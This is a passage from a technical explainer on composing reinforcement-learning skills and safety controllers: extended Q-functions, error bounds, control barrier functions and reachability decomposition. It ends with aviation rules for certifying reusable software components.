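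For "red and square", using the smaller value doesn't work. Going left has a value of 1.7 in both Q-functions, because each skill has a suitable object three steps away. Going right has a value of only 1.5 in both, because the best plan after that step is to turn back. The robot therefore goes left, although the task requires going right and has a true value of 0.8. At the fork, entering either branch has a low value for one of the skills, while waiting a step has a value of 1.8 for both, so the robot waits there forever.

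As the first section explained, an ordinary Q-function reflects only the nearest rewarding goal, so neither skill has any information about the red square.

### One value for each goal

Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve this problem with extended Q-functions, which store a separate value for each goal. During training, the robot gets a large penalty if it heads for one goal and ends at another. The penalty is at least the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, multiplied by the number of steps between the two states furthest apart, so a shorter trip to the wrong goal can't make up for it. Each value therefore describes a trip to one particular object.

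| Object | "Red" | "Square" | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, 3 steps away | 1.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Blue square, 3 steps away | −0.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Red square, 12 steps away | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The red square has the highest number in the last column, so the robot goes right. "Not" works too. The blue square has a value of 1.7 when every object is desirable and −0.3 when none is, so its value for "not red" is 1.7 + (−0.3) − (−0.3) = 1.7. The same calculation gives the red circle −0.3.

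The proof relies on the fact that the best trip to a goal g is the same in every task. The extended Q-function is therefore

Q(s, g, a) = G(s, g, a) + r(g),

where G is the total reward along the best trip that starts with action a, and r(g) is the reward for ending at g. Since G is the same for all tasks, the maximum and minimum affect only r(g). The reflection does too, because (G + 2) + (G + 0) − (G + r) = G + (2 − r). Besides the conditions given in the first section (shared states, actions and deterministic transitions, with rewards that differ only at the goals), an exact result requires the following:

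- All tasks have the same set of goals at which a run can end.
- Future rewards are not discounted, and a policy that never reaches a goal counts as infinitely bad.
- The stored functions are exactly optimal.

Even then, the optimal policy is the one with the highest return, which may not be one that fetches a red square. If the red square were more than 23 steps away, the value of going to it would fall below −0.3, and the optimal policy would end at one of the wrong objects. To guarantee that the robot fetches a red square, the designer must make ending at a wrong object reduce the return more than the longest trip does.

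Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that the method can be much simpler if every goal has one of only two rewards. Each goal then has only two versions of its values, one for tasks where it is desirable and one for tasks where it isn't. Two stored functions, one for "every goal is desirable" and one for "no goal is desirable", therefore contain the values needed for every task. The program applies "and", "or" and "not" to sets of goals, then copies each goal's values from the matching function. For the task "red and square" in the corridor, only the red square is desirable, so the program copies its values from the first function and those of the other two objects from the second.

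Random transitions invalidate the formula for Q because a trip may end at a different goal from the intended one. The smallest version of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's counterexample has two goals, each worth 1 if it is desirable. Two of the actions each lead to a different goal with certainty, and each carries a penalty of 0.5. A third action has a penalty of only 0.125 but leads to either goal with equal probability. If both goals are desirable, the third action is best and returns 0.875. But it fails half the time for a robot heading for one particular goal, so the action that is certain to reach that goal has the higher stored value. The combined policy therefore gets only 0.5, and more accurate training would not help.

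### Errors that stop growing

Suppose that the theorem's other conditions hold but every stored function may be wrong by up to e. If two numbers each change by at most e, the larger and the smaller also change by at most e, so "or" and "and" don't increase the maximum error. "Not" uses three stored functions, and its error can reach 3e. For example, if the values for "every goal" and "no goal" are both 0.1 too high and the skill's own value is 0.1 too low, the result is 0.3 too high.

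Negating a whole formula seems to make matters worse, because it adds up to 2e to whatever error the formula already has. Five negations inside one another would then allow an error of 11e. But let S be the sum of the stored values for "every goal" and "no goal". For any numbers x and y,

S − (S − x) = x, and S − min(x, y) = max(S − x, S − y).

These identities hold even if the stored values are wrong, so the program can move every "not" inwards until it applies to a single skill, without changing the result. Each skill, negated or not, is then within 3e of its true value, and the remaining "and" and "or" operations don't increase that bound. A formula of any length is therefore within 3e of its true value, provided that every "not" uses the same two stored functions for S. The goal-set method only copies stored values, so its error never exceeds e.

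"Not" can also change which action looks best. Suppose going left is truly 0.1 better than going right for reaching some goal, and the three stored functions give differences of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2. All three favour left, but the reflection gives 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.1, which favours right. By contrast, if two functions both rank left above right for a goal, so do their maximum and minimum.

### From wrong values to lost return

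A value that is slightly wrong does no harm if the robot still chooses the right action. Let d be the largest error in the combined function. The best action's value may be d too low and another action's value d too high, so the robot is certain to choose correctly only if

d < half the gap between the best and second-best actions.

In the corridor, going right has a value of 0.8 for "red and square", and waiting one step has a value of 0.7. The gap is 0.1, so d must be below 0.05. If the formula contains a "not", e must be below about 0.017. The choice of object is much less sensitive to errors, because the best value for either wrong object is −0.3, which is 1.1 below the value of going right. An error of 0.2 could therefore make the robot stand still, but it could not make the robot prefer a wrong object at the start.

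If the error is larger than half the gap, the robot may choose an action whose true value is up to 2d below the best. It may do this at every step, so with discount factor γ it can lose up to

2d + γ · 2d + γ² · 2d + … = 2d / (1 − γ).

With e = 0.1, a formula containing "not" has d = 0.3. For γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is then 0.6/0.01 = 60, compared with 20 for a formula without "not". Both bounds are useless if returns lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.05 for every formula, e would have to be below about 0.00008. Without discounting, as in the exactness theorem, the bound is infinite unless something limits the length of a run.

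A small error in the stored values can cause a loss almost as large as the factor 1/(1 − γ) suggests. For example, a robot can collect a reward of 1 now or wait a step. With γ = 0.99, collecting has a value of 1 and waiting has a value of 0.99. If the stored values are 0.994 and 0.996, each is off by only 0.006, but the robot always waits and never collects the reward. Its loss is 1, and the bound for this error is 1.2.

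Most learned functions do less damage than this because their errors vary from state to state, so a robot that chooses poorly on one tile often chooses well on the next. This is a reason to expect good performance, but it doesn't guarantee it.

### Longer formulas and noisy estimates

The 3e bound doesn't depend on the length of the formula, but the typical error can. Suppose several independent estimates of a value of 0.5 are each equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. A single estimate is 0.5 on average, the larger of two is 0.55 on average, and the largest of ten is 0.6 in all but one case in 1,024. Long chains of "or" therefore push the result up, towards the error limit of e, and long chains of "and" push it down in the same way.

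Even a formula without "or" ends with a maximum, because the robot picks the highest value over all goals and actions. This choice favours values that happen to be too high. The combined value will therefore tend to overestimate the return, even if each stored value is right on average.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made the closest measurements of this effect. They compared the original method with their own goal-set method in simulated buildings with 4, 8 and 16 goals. The original method used two, three and four base skills respectively, as well as the "every goal" and "no goal" functions. With 16 goals, a task with eight desirable goals may need an "or" of eight terms, each joining four skills by "and". The goal-set method earned higher returns when the functions were only partly trained, but both methods were optimal with enough training.

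Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof then retrained the functions with random slips on up to half of all moves, and tested 682 tasks in the largest building. Both methods stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare, but the original method's returns fell more sharply as slips became more common. They suggest that errors pass from one operation to the next, and that "not" is the most harmful because it combines three approximate functions. In a video game with only two base skills and short formulas, the goal-set method did not have this advantage.

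These results fit the explanation, but they don't show how much error each extra operation adds. Larger buildings have more goals as well as longer formulas, and slips violate both methods' conditions for exactness.

Short formulas have worked well with neural networks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained networks to collect blue objects and to collect squares in a simple game, using images as input. Combined, the networks could collect "blue or square", "blue and square", and "blue or square but not both" without further training. The researchers expect that errors in the networks will usually matter far more than violations of the theorem's assumptions. If so, the accuracy of the stored value functions deserves more of an engineer's attention than whether the robot sometimes slips.

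### Bounds when the combination isn't exact

Rewards often depend on more than where a run ends. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, allow any rewards and random transitions, with discounting. They define "or" by taking the larger of the two rewards at every step, "and" by taking the smaller, and "not" by reversing the sign of the reward. The combined values are then no longer exact, but each is a bound on the optimal one:

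| Combination | Bound on the optimal value |
|---|---|
| Q₁ or Q₂ | At least the larger of Q₁ and Q₂ |
| Q₁ and Q₂ | At most the smaller of Q₁ and Q₂ |
| Not Q | At least −Q |

The bound for "or" holds because the robot could follow whichever old skill has the higher value, and the new reward is never smaller than that skill's reward. If the stored functions are exact, the combined policy earns at least as much as that skill would, even with random transitions, because it always takes the action with the highest value under either skill.

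"And" doesn't, because the smaller value is only an upper limit. At the start of the corridor, this limit is 1.7 for ordinary Q-functions, while the true value is 0.8. Two skills may each have a high value even though no policy can do well at both. (The minimum of two safety margins has the same weakness.)

To bound "and" from below, Adamczyk and colleagues subtract the value function of another task, whose rewards measure how far the combined function is from being consistent. The robot would have to learn this function too, unless the designer replaced it with a cruder limit. If the stored functions are wrong by up to e, the upper limit for "and" rises by only e, but the lower limit falls by 2e/(1 − γ), which is 20 when e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

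In one experiment, a robot in a small maze had to reach rewards on the left "or" at the bottom. Either old skill was enough to earn a high return. One version of the training method performed very well, but its stored values kept violating the lower bound long after its performance had levelled off. High returns therefore don't show that a method's values are accurate enough to use in another formula.

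Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, derive upper and lower bounds from any estimate Q, however a designer obtained it. For each state and action, they calculate the mismatch

Δ = r + γV′ − Q,

where r is the reward for the step and V′ is the expected value of the next state according to the same estimate. If m and M are the smallest and largest mismatches anywhere, the optimal value lies between

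r + γ(V′ + m/(1 − γ)) and r + γ(V′ + M/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and mismatches of at most 0.0005 in either direction, this determines the optimal value to within about 0.05. The calculation would also reveal the fault at the fork in the corridor, where the merged function gives waiting a value of 1.8. Waiting has a reward of −0.1 and leaves the robot at the fork, where the best value is still 1.8, so waiting should have a value of 1.7.

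This check requires no new training and doesn't rely on the conditions for exactness, but it has to cover every state and action in the new task. In their experiments, the researchers instead used the largest and smallest mismatches in a batch of recorded steps, which they acknowledge is not exact. A state outside the batch could have a much larger mismatch.

### What the robot crosses on the way

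A robot that follows an exact value function may still cross water, because the original "not" applies only to where a run ends. Leahy and colleagues add penalties for what the robot crosses. Their two versions of safety, introduced in an earlier section, are called "minimum-violation" and "prioritized safety".

A minimum-violation path reaches a suitable goal and enters as few other marked regions as possible. Each unsuitable region entered counts equally, no matter how many steps the path takes inside it, so a long drive through one puddle is better than a short drive across two rugs. A prioritized-safety path never enters regions the user has forbidden and enters as few of the others as possible.

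Both versions use a scale of penalties in which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. If the penalty for a step is 0.1 and the multiplier is 50, the penalty is 5 for entering an unsuitable region and 250 for entering a forbidden region or ending at an unsuitable goal. The penalty for ending at a different goal from the one the robot was heading for is 12,500.

This scale makes accuracy harder to achieve. An error of 0.1% of 12,500 is 12.5, which is more than the penalty for crossing two unsuitable regions. A network with this error could easily send the robot over a rug unnecessarily, though the penalty of 250 for water would still be much larger than the error. Leahy and colleagues report that the penalties made training less likely to converge. In a test with images, they first trained the robot to reach its goals, then added the penalties.

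The proofs for both versions assume deterministic transitions, a large enough multiplier, and exactly optimal value functions. For "and", at least one goal must satisfy both skills. Prioritized safety needs a further assumption, because separately trained "not" skills can interfere with each other.

Suppose the robot can take three routes to the shelf, one across water, one across oil, and one across two rugs. The skill "not through water" gives the oil route the highest value because it crosses only one unsuitable region, and "not through oil" gives the water route the highest value for the same reason. To avoid both water and oil, the robot must cross the rugs. When it combines the skills with "and", the water and oil routes each get a very low value from one skill, so the robot takes a step towards the rugs. But from there, each skill gives the highest value to turning back towards its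 own best route. The robot turns back, both routes again get very low values, and the cycle repeats forever, so the robot avoids the water and the oil but never reaches the shelf. Leahy and colleagues call this "chattering".

The cause is much the same as in the red-square example. An extended Q-function reflects only the best route to each goal. Here the right route isn't the best one for either skill, so the stored values don't lead the robot along it.

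Leahy and colleagues offer two ways to rule this out. The designer can allow only one "not" skill in each formula and train combinations such as "neither water nor oil" in advance. Alternatively, the robot can store extra routes beforehand for different sets of regions it may have to cross. With ten regions there are 1,024 such sets, so this is practical only if the designer knows that just a few of them matter.

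In practice, prioritized safety often worked without these precautions. The researchers demonstrated their methods in a small grid, a game with image observations and a physics simulation with continuous movements. In the physics simulation they used only the minimum-violation version, because prioritized safety may require an action that is not the best for either skill. In the neural network demonstrations, they selected the best policies from four random seeds, so the results show that the methods can work but not how reliably.

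## Why two safe controllers may have no safe combination

Combining skills with "and" can fail even when every value function is exact and the only requirement is safety. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s in a single lane, with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. It can brake at 8 m/s², so it can stop in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres, 5 metres short of the obstacle. If instead the road ahead is clear but a truck follows 10 metres behind at a constant 20 m/s, the car can avoid the truck by not braking, and the gap stays at 10 metres.

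If the obstacle and the truck are both there, no controller can prevent a collision, even though one controller avoids the obstacle and another avoids the truck. If we ignore the car's length, the gaps in front of and behind the car add up to the distance between the truck and the obstacle, which is 40 − 20t metres after t seconds. After 2 seconds there is no room left for the car.

### The best achievable margin

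A safety value function gives the best worst-case margin achievable from each state:

V(s) = max over controllers of (min over time of m), starting from s.

Here m is the distance to the hazard, counted as negative once a collision has happened. The safe set contains the states where V is at least 0. In the example, V is 5 metres for the obstacle and 10 metres for the truck.

As with the reward-based value functions in the previous section, the smaller of the two values is only an upper limit for "and":

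V(both) ≤ min(V(obstacle), V(truck)).

The two sides are equal only if one controller can achieve the smaller margin against both hazards at once. Here the right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is negative. If either of the separate value functions is negative, the state is therefore unsafe, but two positive values don't prove that it is safe. The fork with one-way doors is the same problem with targets instead of hazards.

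With "or", the error goes in the other direction. Suppose a car has to keep moving along a road where roadworks close a short stretch of the left lane at 200 metres and a short stretch of the right lane at 400 metres. Let A be "on an open part of the left lane" and B be "on an open part of the right lane". The car can satisfy neither "always A" nor "always B", but it can satisfy "always (A or B)" by changing lanes twice.

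For "always A, or always B", the car picks one controller at the start and keeps it, so the joint value is exactly the larger of the two separate values. For "always (A or B)", the joint value can be larger than that but never smaller. Using the larger separate value for the second task is therefore safe, but it may lead a designer to reject a task that the car could perform.

### When splitting a system is exact

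Engineers usually compute safety value functions on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, put the practical limit at about five variables. Splitting a larger system into parts, analysing each part and combining the results would help.

In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016), Chen, Herbert and colleagues worked out when this gives the exact answer. One of their examples is a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state is its position (x, y) and its heading. They split the state into two parts, one containing x and the heading, and the other containing y and the heading. The same steering input controls both parts.

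Suppose the car must avoid a square obstacle. It is inside the square only if x and y are both in the square's range, so it can avoid the square at a given moment by keeping either coordinate out of range. The steering only has to achieve one of these. But if the car must keep both x out of one range and y out of another, the same steering must do both, and one may require a left turn while the other requires a right turn.

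| Task at a given moment | Parts share a control | Parts have separate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Be in target 1 or target 2 | Exact | Exact |
| Be in target 1 and target 2 | Not exact | Exact |
| Avoid being in regions 1 and 2 at once | Exact | Exact |
| Avoid region 1 and also region 2 | Not exact | Exact |

The car between the obstacle and the truck is an example of the last row, because it must avoid two hazards with the same pedals.

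These results apply to a single moment, and a requirement over a period is harder to split. Suppose the car can't avoid crossing the square's x range during the first second and its y range during the third. It never enters the square, because it is never in both ranges at once. But a program that records only that each crossing must happen at some time will wrongly predict a collision. Chen and colleagues solve this by combining the parts separately for each moment and then joining the results for all moments. Their proof that this method is exact for unavoidable collisions requires the combined set for each moment to be non-empty.

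Splitting can save a lot of computation. For the steered car, calculating the unsafe states for one moment took about 80 minutes on a fine three-dimensional grid and about 30 seconds when split into two parts, and the plotted results were indistinguishable. If disturbances such as wind affect both parts, the method can still give a cautious answer where it would otherwise give an exact one.

### Leaky corners

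Control engineers call a region a "leaky corner" when a system there can avoid each hazard separately but not all of them together. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three air taxis. The taxis must fly at 60 knots or more, so they can't stop in the air, and they can turn by only about 6° per second.

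Taxi 1 flies at 110 knots. Taxis 2 and 3 approach from about 1.3 km ahead, one on each side of its path. Every pair of taxis starts in its own safe set, and when only taxis 1 and 2 are present, they avoid each other. With all three present, the taxis come closer than the required safety distance even though all of them try to keep apart.

An exact calculation for all three taxis would show which states are safe, but it would take far too much computation. The safety value function for a pair has five variables and took less than an hour to compute on a graphics processor. For three taxis it would have nine variables, and with 50 grid points per variable, the four extra ones would multiply the work by about six million. Choi and colleagues say that finding leaky corners without such a calculation is an open problem.

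They offer a cautious test instead. Beyond a certain distance, which they call the potential conflict range, a taxi can keep clear of another whatever the other one does. For a safety distance of 0.67 km, this range is about 1.4 km. If every pair that includes taxi 1 is safe and at most one other taxi is within this range of it, taxi 1 can coordinate with that neighbour while the more distant taxis stay out of its way. Taxi 1 can therefore avoid all the others, but the others might still collide with each other while keeping clear of it.

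Choi and colleagues use the range to train the taxis' policies. A policy loses reward when two or more neighbours are within the range and getting closer, so it learns to avoid crowded situations. During flight, a safety filter corrects each taxi's actions, taking into account only its most urgent neighbour. The method reduced conflicts in simulations and in flights with small drones. The proof for the filter covers only one pair at a time, so safety with three or more taxis depends partly on what the policies have learned.

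### Several barrier functions in one controller

A safety filter of this kind uses a control barrier function B, which is at least 0 on the states the system is allowed to occupy. (The barrier function in the first section had the opposite sign.) In each of those states, some available action must satisfy

Ḃ ≥ −γB,

where Ḃ is the rate of change of B and γ is a positive constant. The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Choi and colleagues obtain B by subtracting the required distance from the safety value function.

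For the car and the obstacle, let B = d − v²/16, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. This is the distance left over after an emergency stop. With γ = 1, the condition on the car's acceleration a becomes

a ≤ −8 + 8B/v.

At the start, B = 5 and v = 20, so the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more. If the obstacle were 45 metres away, B would be 20 and the car would not have to brake yet.

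Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, describe how a filter handles several barrier functions B₁, B₂ and so on. Given an action u* proposed by a skill, it chooses the action u that minimizes

|u − u*|², subject to Ḃᵢ ≥ −γBᵢ for every i.

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem computers solve quickly. In the models they consider, Ḃᵢ changes in proportion to the action, so each condition normally rules out every action on one side of a line or plane. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If no action meets all the conditions, the program is infeasible and the filter has no action to return.

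The car shows how this can happen. Suppose it can accelerate at up to 4 m/s². When it is q m/s slower than the truck and the gap behind it is g metres, a suitable barrier function for the truck is g − q²/8. The condition is then

a ≥ 4 − 4(g − q²/8)/q.

At the start the car is as fast as the truck, so q = 0 and the truck doesn't restrict the car's acceleration yet. If the driving skill proposes to hold the speed, the filter brakes at 6 m/s² and reports no problem, although the collision is already unavoidable. Half a second later, the car must brake at 6.6 m/s² or more to satisfy the obstacle condition, but at no more than 6.1 m/s² to satisfy the truck condition, so the program has no solution. Finding a solution at one moment therefore doesn't show that the system is safe. Engineers have to prove that a solution exists in every state the system may reach.

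For systems without limits on their actions, Molnar and Ames give an exact test. Multiply each condition by a weight λᵢ that is zero or positive, and add the results. For every choice of weights that makes the action u cancel out of the sum, the rest must satisfy

Σ λᵢ(Ḃᵢ + γBᵢ) ≥ 0.

If it doesn't, no action can satisfy all the conditions. For the car, the obstacle condition limits the acceleration from above and the truck condition limits it from below, so the weights cancel the acceleration. After half a second, the remainder is negative.

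Real motors and brakes have limits, which can make two conditions incompatible even if they pass this test. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a cart gliding into a corner between two walls. Suppose the walls meet at a right angle, and the cart is 0.25 metres from the point where they meet and moving straight towards it at 1 m/s. Its thrusters can accelerate it by up to 1 m/s² along its path and up to 1 m/s² sideways.

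By braking fully, the cart can avoid the left-hand wall if it also thrusts fully to the right, or the right-hand wall if it also thrusts fully to the left. To satisfy both conditions, it would have to brake at 2 m/s², twice what its thrusters can deliver. The collision is unavoidable because a cart that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 metres to stop.

Breeden and Panagou show that engineers can still design the barrier functions separately if they assume weaker thrusters than the cart has. Suppose they design each function for half the thrust in each direction. The cart must then start to brake 0.5 metres from the tip, where each wall requires half the braking power and half the sideways thrust. When the filter adds the two responses, the sideways thrusts cancel and the braking adds up to exactly full power.

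This works only if the responses to different hazards don't oppose each other, meaning that the angle between them is at most 90°. Braking for the obstacle and accelerating away from the truck are exact opposites, so assuming weaker brakes would not be enough to make those two conditions compatible. For cases like this, Breeden and Panagou propose an algorithm that checks states where the boundaries of several barrier functions meet and removes those with conflicts. The remaining set is usually smaller than the true safe set.

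### Putting "and" and "or" into one barrier function

Molnar and Ames also avoid having several conditions by merging all the barrier functions into one. A robot avoids a rectangular pillar if at every moment it is to the left of it, to the right, in front or behind. This is an "always (A or B)" requirement with four alternatives, and the natural way to combine the four functions is to take the largest. But the largest function can change abruptly at the corners of the pillar, which makes the robot's commands jump. They therefore use a smooth approximation:

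B = (1/κ) ln(e^(κB₁) + e^(κB₂) + … + e^(κB_N)).

This approximation is never smaller than the largest of the N functions and exceeds it by at most (ln N)/κ. With four functions and κ = 10, the difference is at most 0.14. If the designer subtracts (ln N)/κ, every state with B ≥ 0 satisfies the original requirement. A similar formula approximates the smallest function for "and", and designers can nest the two formulas. In one simulation, a robot avoided three pillars using a single function built from twelve others.

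The error bounds show that the merged function describes the required region accurately, but not that the robot can stay in that region. Molnar and Ames note that the merged function may not be a valid barrier function. At the start of the car example, the smooth minimum of 5 and 10 is almost exactly 5, although a collision is certain. Their simulations don't test this problem, because the simulated robots can change velocity instantly and never need room to brake.

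*Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends "and" and "or" to requirements such as "at least 3 of these 10 drones must stay in the area". Although 968 combinations of drones satisfy this requirement, the method needs only ten conditions, one per drone. It sorts the barrier functions by value and keeps the third largest from becoming negative. This describes the required region exactly, without smoothing.

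Ong and colleagues still have to check that some action satisfies all the conditions, and they leave a full account of when such an action exists to future work. They expect fewer problems with teams of drones because each drone has its own motors. Separate controls give the same advantage when engineers split a system into parts.

### Exact value functions for sequences of tasks

Suppose there is no truck, and the car must pass a gate 10 metres ahead and then stop before the obstacle, which is 20 metres beyond the gate. If the car doesn't brake before the gate, it passes the gate at 20 m/s and needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The value function for "reach the gate" doesn't reflect this, because the car reaches the gate whether or not it brakes first.

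*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* shows how to combine the tasks correctly. In this paper, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, first compute the value function V for avoiding the obstacle. If r is a function that is positive at the gate and negative elsewhere, they replace it with

new r = min(r, V).

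A state now counts as a success only if the car is at the gate and can still avoid the obstacle. In the example, this means passing the gate at no more than 17.9 m/s. The final step is to compute a new value function for reaching this smaller set of target states while avoiding the obstacle on the way. The result is exact and shows that the car can complete the task by braking early.

The later task can therefore reuse an old value function, but the earlier task needs a new one because its target has changed. In a longer sequence, the calculation starts with the last task and works backwards, so changing the last task may mean recomputing all the earlier value functions. The containment rule for controllers works on a similar principle.

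Hirsch and colleagues apply the method to drug doses. A treatment has to deliver enough of a drug through the blood without letting the concentration in the kidneys become toxic. Any drug still in the blood when the treatment reaches its goal will pass through the kidneys afterwards, so the treatment must also avoid toxic levels after that point.

For two targets that can be visited in any order, the method counts reaching one as a success only if the robot can still reach the other from there. At the fork with one-way doors, this correctly shows that the robot can't visit both branches. With more targets, the calculation needs a value function for every possible nonempty set of remaining targets, so ten targets would require 1,023 value functions.

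These formulas remain exact when an adversary controls the disturbances, but some simpler ones don't. Without disturbances, a planner could compute the value of visiting each of the two targets first, then take the larger. If wind or a current determines which target comes first, the system may always reach both even though it can't guarantee either order. The larger value would then wrongly indicate failure.

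Sequences with disturbances also require that delaying the start of the later task never makes it easier. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) proves that this condition is sufficient for an exact result and gives a counterexample in which it doesn't hold. The counterexample is much like a boat drifting without an engine that must pass a checkpoint and, from then on, stay out of a storm. The checkpoint is open once before the storm and again after it.

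The boat always succeeds. If it misses the storm, its first pass through the checkpoint counts. If it drifts into the storm, it is still close enough to pass the checkpoint afterwards, and that pass counts instead. But the formula counts the first pass only if, during the first opening, the boat is already guaranteed to complete the rest of the task. Since the boat might still drift into the storm, that pass isn't counted. By the second opening, the boat may have drifted too far away, so the formula indicates that the task can fail. Hirsch and colleagues show that this problem can't arise if each stage of a sequence forbids only things that the previous stage also forbids.

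### Postponing a task forever

Even an exact value function for the whole task doesn't ensure that a robot completes it. In the two-state example of So and colleagues, described earlier, the goal is always one step away, so waiting has the same value as going and the robot may wait forever. More accurate training would not help, because the value function is already exact. Discounting would make waiting less attractive, but Alur and colleagues showed that it can also change which policy is best.

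The fix uses V(s, T), the value the robot can achieve from state s within T steps. The policy first finds the smallest T for which V(s, T) equals the value without a time limit. At each step, it takes the best action for the current T and then reduces T by one. In the example, T starts at 1. With one step left, going to the goal has value 1 and waiting has value 0, so the robot goes to the goal.

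For a sequence, the robot also has to know when to move on. It switches to the next task when continuing the current one can't improve the final result. If it must keep visiting several places forever, it cycles through them in a fixed order. A proof by So and colleagues shows that these policies are optimal for a large class of temporal-logic requirements if transitions are deterministic and the functions that score each state take only finitely many values. The class includes many tasks joined by "and", because a program can rewrite them as a single nested task, but it excludes some requirements with several "eventually" conditions inside an "always".

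A safety filter can cause the same endless delay. A filter built by So and colleagues instead blocks an action only if it would make the whole task impossible. In a simulated grid, two agents had to do a series of jobs while staying exactly two squares apart. One agent followed a policy for the jobs, and the other was only trying to get coffee. The agents blocked each other and never finished when the filter checked only safety, but they did finish when it checked the whole task.

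However, this filter doesn't guarantee success for every task. If a skill keeps proposing to wait and waiting never makes the task impossible, the filter never intervenes. A proof by So and colleagues shows that the filter ensures success if every "until" or "eventually" in the requirement has a deadline. In the grid, the agents had to keep returning to two places with no deadline for each visit, so the proof doesn't cover their success.

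## Reusing pre-approved components in safety-critical engineering

Long before anyone trained a skill, aircraft and car makers wanted to reuse an already assured part in a second product without repeating all the work of showing that it was safe. Their rules for doing this work much like contracts. The supplier is responsible for the guarantee, and whoever builds the part into a larger system is responsible for making sure the guarantee's assumptions hold there.

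### What an acceptance letter covers

Suppose a company writes an operating system for flight computers and wants to sell it to several manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its advisory circular *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the agency still lists as active, explains how the company can get credit for its evidence in each new project. The evidence has to meet the objectives of DO-178B, a standard for developing and checking aircraft software.

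For each objective, the developer claims full, partial or no credit. Full credit means the integrator, the company that combines the component with other software, has nothing left to do for that objective. If any task remains, the credit is only partial, even if the developer has specified exactly how to do it. The developer must also state the assumptions behind each claim, for example that the integrator will use the same compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) with the same settings. An integrator that changes the compiler loses the credit that depends on this assumption.

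Developers can rarely get full credit for anything that depends on the rest of the system. The integrator must check that all the programs together fit in memory and finish on time, trace how data and control pass between them, and test the component on the actual hardware. Ground and flight tests are also still required.

The FAA issues an acceptance letter for a reusable component after certifying the first product that contains it. Later projects can use the component without another FAA review of its data, as long as it is unchanged, its use stays within the letter's limits, and no new concern arises. The letter states that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

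The letter covers one exact version of the component. If anyone changes the component, engineers must work out what the change could affect and obtain acceptance again as part of a project. The developer also keeps a list of all users so that they can share fault reports. If the FAA orders a correction to one system that contains the component, the component may lose its reusable status. A library of robot skills would need similar records, because a fault in one version of a "fetch" skill would be present in every robot that uses that version.

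### Many functions on one computer

Aircraft traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share one computer. The main guidance is DO-297, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2005. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) explains how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the European version, ED-124.

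The supplier of the platform (the shared computer and its operating system) must define a usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions that users must respect for the platform to keep its documented properties. Each application supplier checks its own program against the list, and the integrator then checks the whole set of programs.

DO-297 also defines a system as "composable" if adding an application doesn't invalidate any verified requirement of the applications already there. This is the property that the designer of a skill library would most like to have. Engineers can verify a new application on a composable platform without retesting all the others.

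Composability relies on robust partitioning, which keeps applications apart even if the hardware fails or one of them contains a design error. For example, the platform might give an application 10 milliseconds out of every 50. If the application gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes its own 10 milliseconds and the others still get their 40. However, the separation depends on the hardware. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (Matthews and VanderLeest, 2021) points out that DO-297 predates the use of multicore processors in avionics. On a multicore processor, two applications can run at the same time and slow each other down by competing for memory, even if neither can change the other's data.

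Europe does not use acceptance letters for software components. EASA calls them "not feasible" in its system, where it approves aircraft, changes to aircraft, and certain kinds of equipment. A manufacturer can still reuse evidence from an earlier project, but it must show that the evidence is suitable and take full responsibility for it. Formal credit requires a separate equipment authorization for the platform, or for the platform with its applications. This authorization doesn't establish that the equipment suits a particular aircraft. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft revision of the US guidance, contains much the same scheme.

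### Why approval belongs to the whole aircraft

*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) examines whether regulators could approve parts separately, and uses Concorde's tyres to show the difficulty. In normal operation, the tyres affect the aircraft through their contact with the runway and the heat they give off after take-off. Engineers can derive requirements such as strength and durability from these effects. But a tyre that disintegrates can also puncture the fuel tanks in the wings, and the normal requirements don't cover this. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on another aircraft, so engineers have to examine the tyre and the aircraft together.

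Rushby concludes that separate certification is infeasible in its most general form, but that a narrower version could work for programs sharing a computer. This version requires partitioning, so that a failed program can affect the others only by sending wrong data or doing its own job badly. The platform has to enforce the partitioning, because a failed program might overwrite the others' memory. Each program also needs assumptions and guarantees for both normal and abnormal operation. For example, the controller for a thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, may normally use data from the engine controller, but it must still do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt.

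To prevent a chain reaction, Rushby ranks guarantees by level. Level 0 is normal operation, and higher levels are progressively weaker guarantees. Faults inside a component have levels on a matching scale. The requirement, which he calls controlled failure, is:

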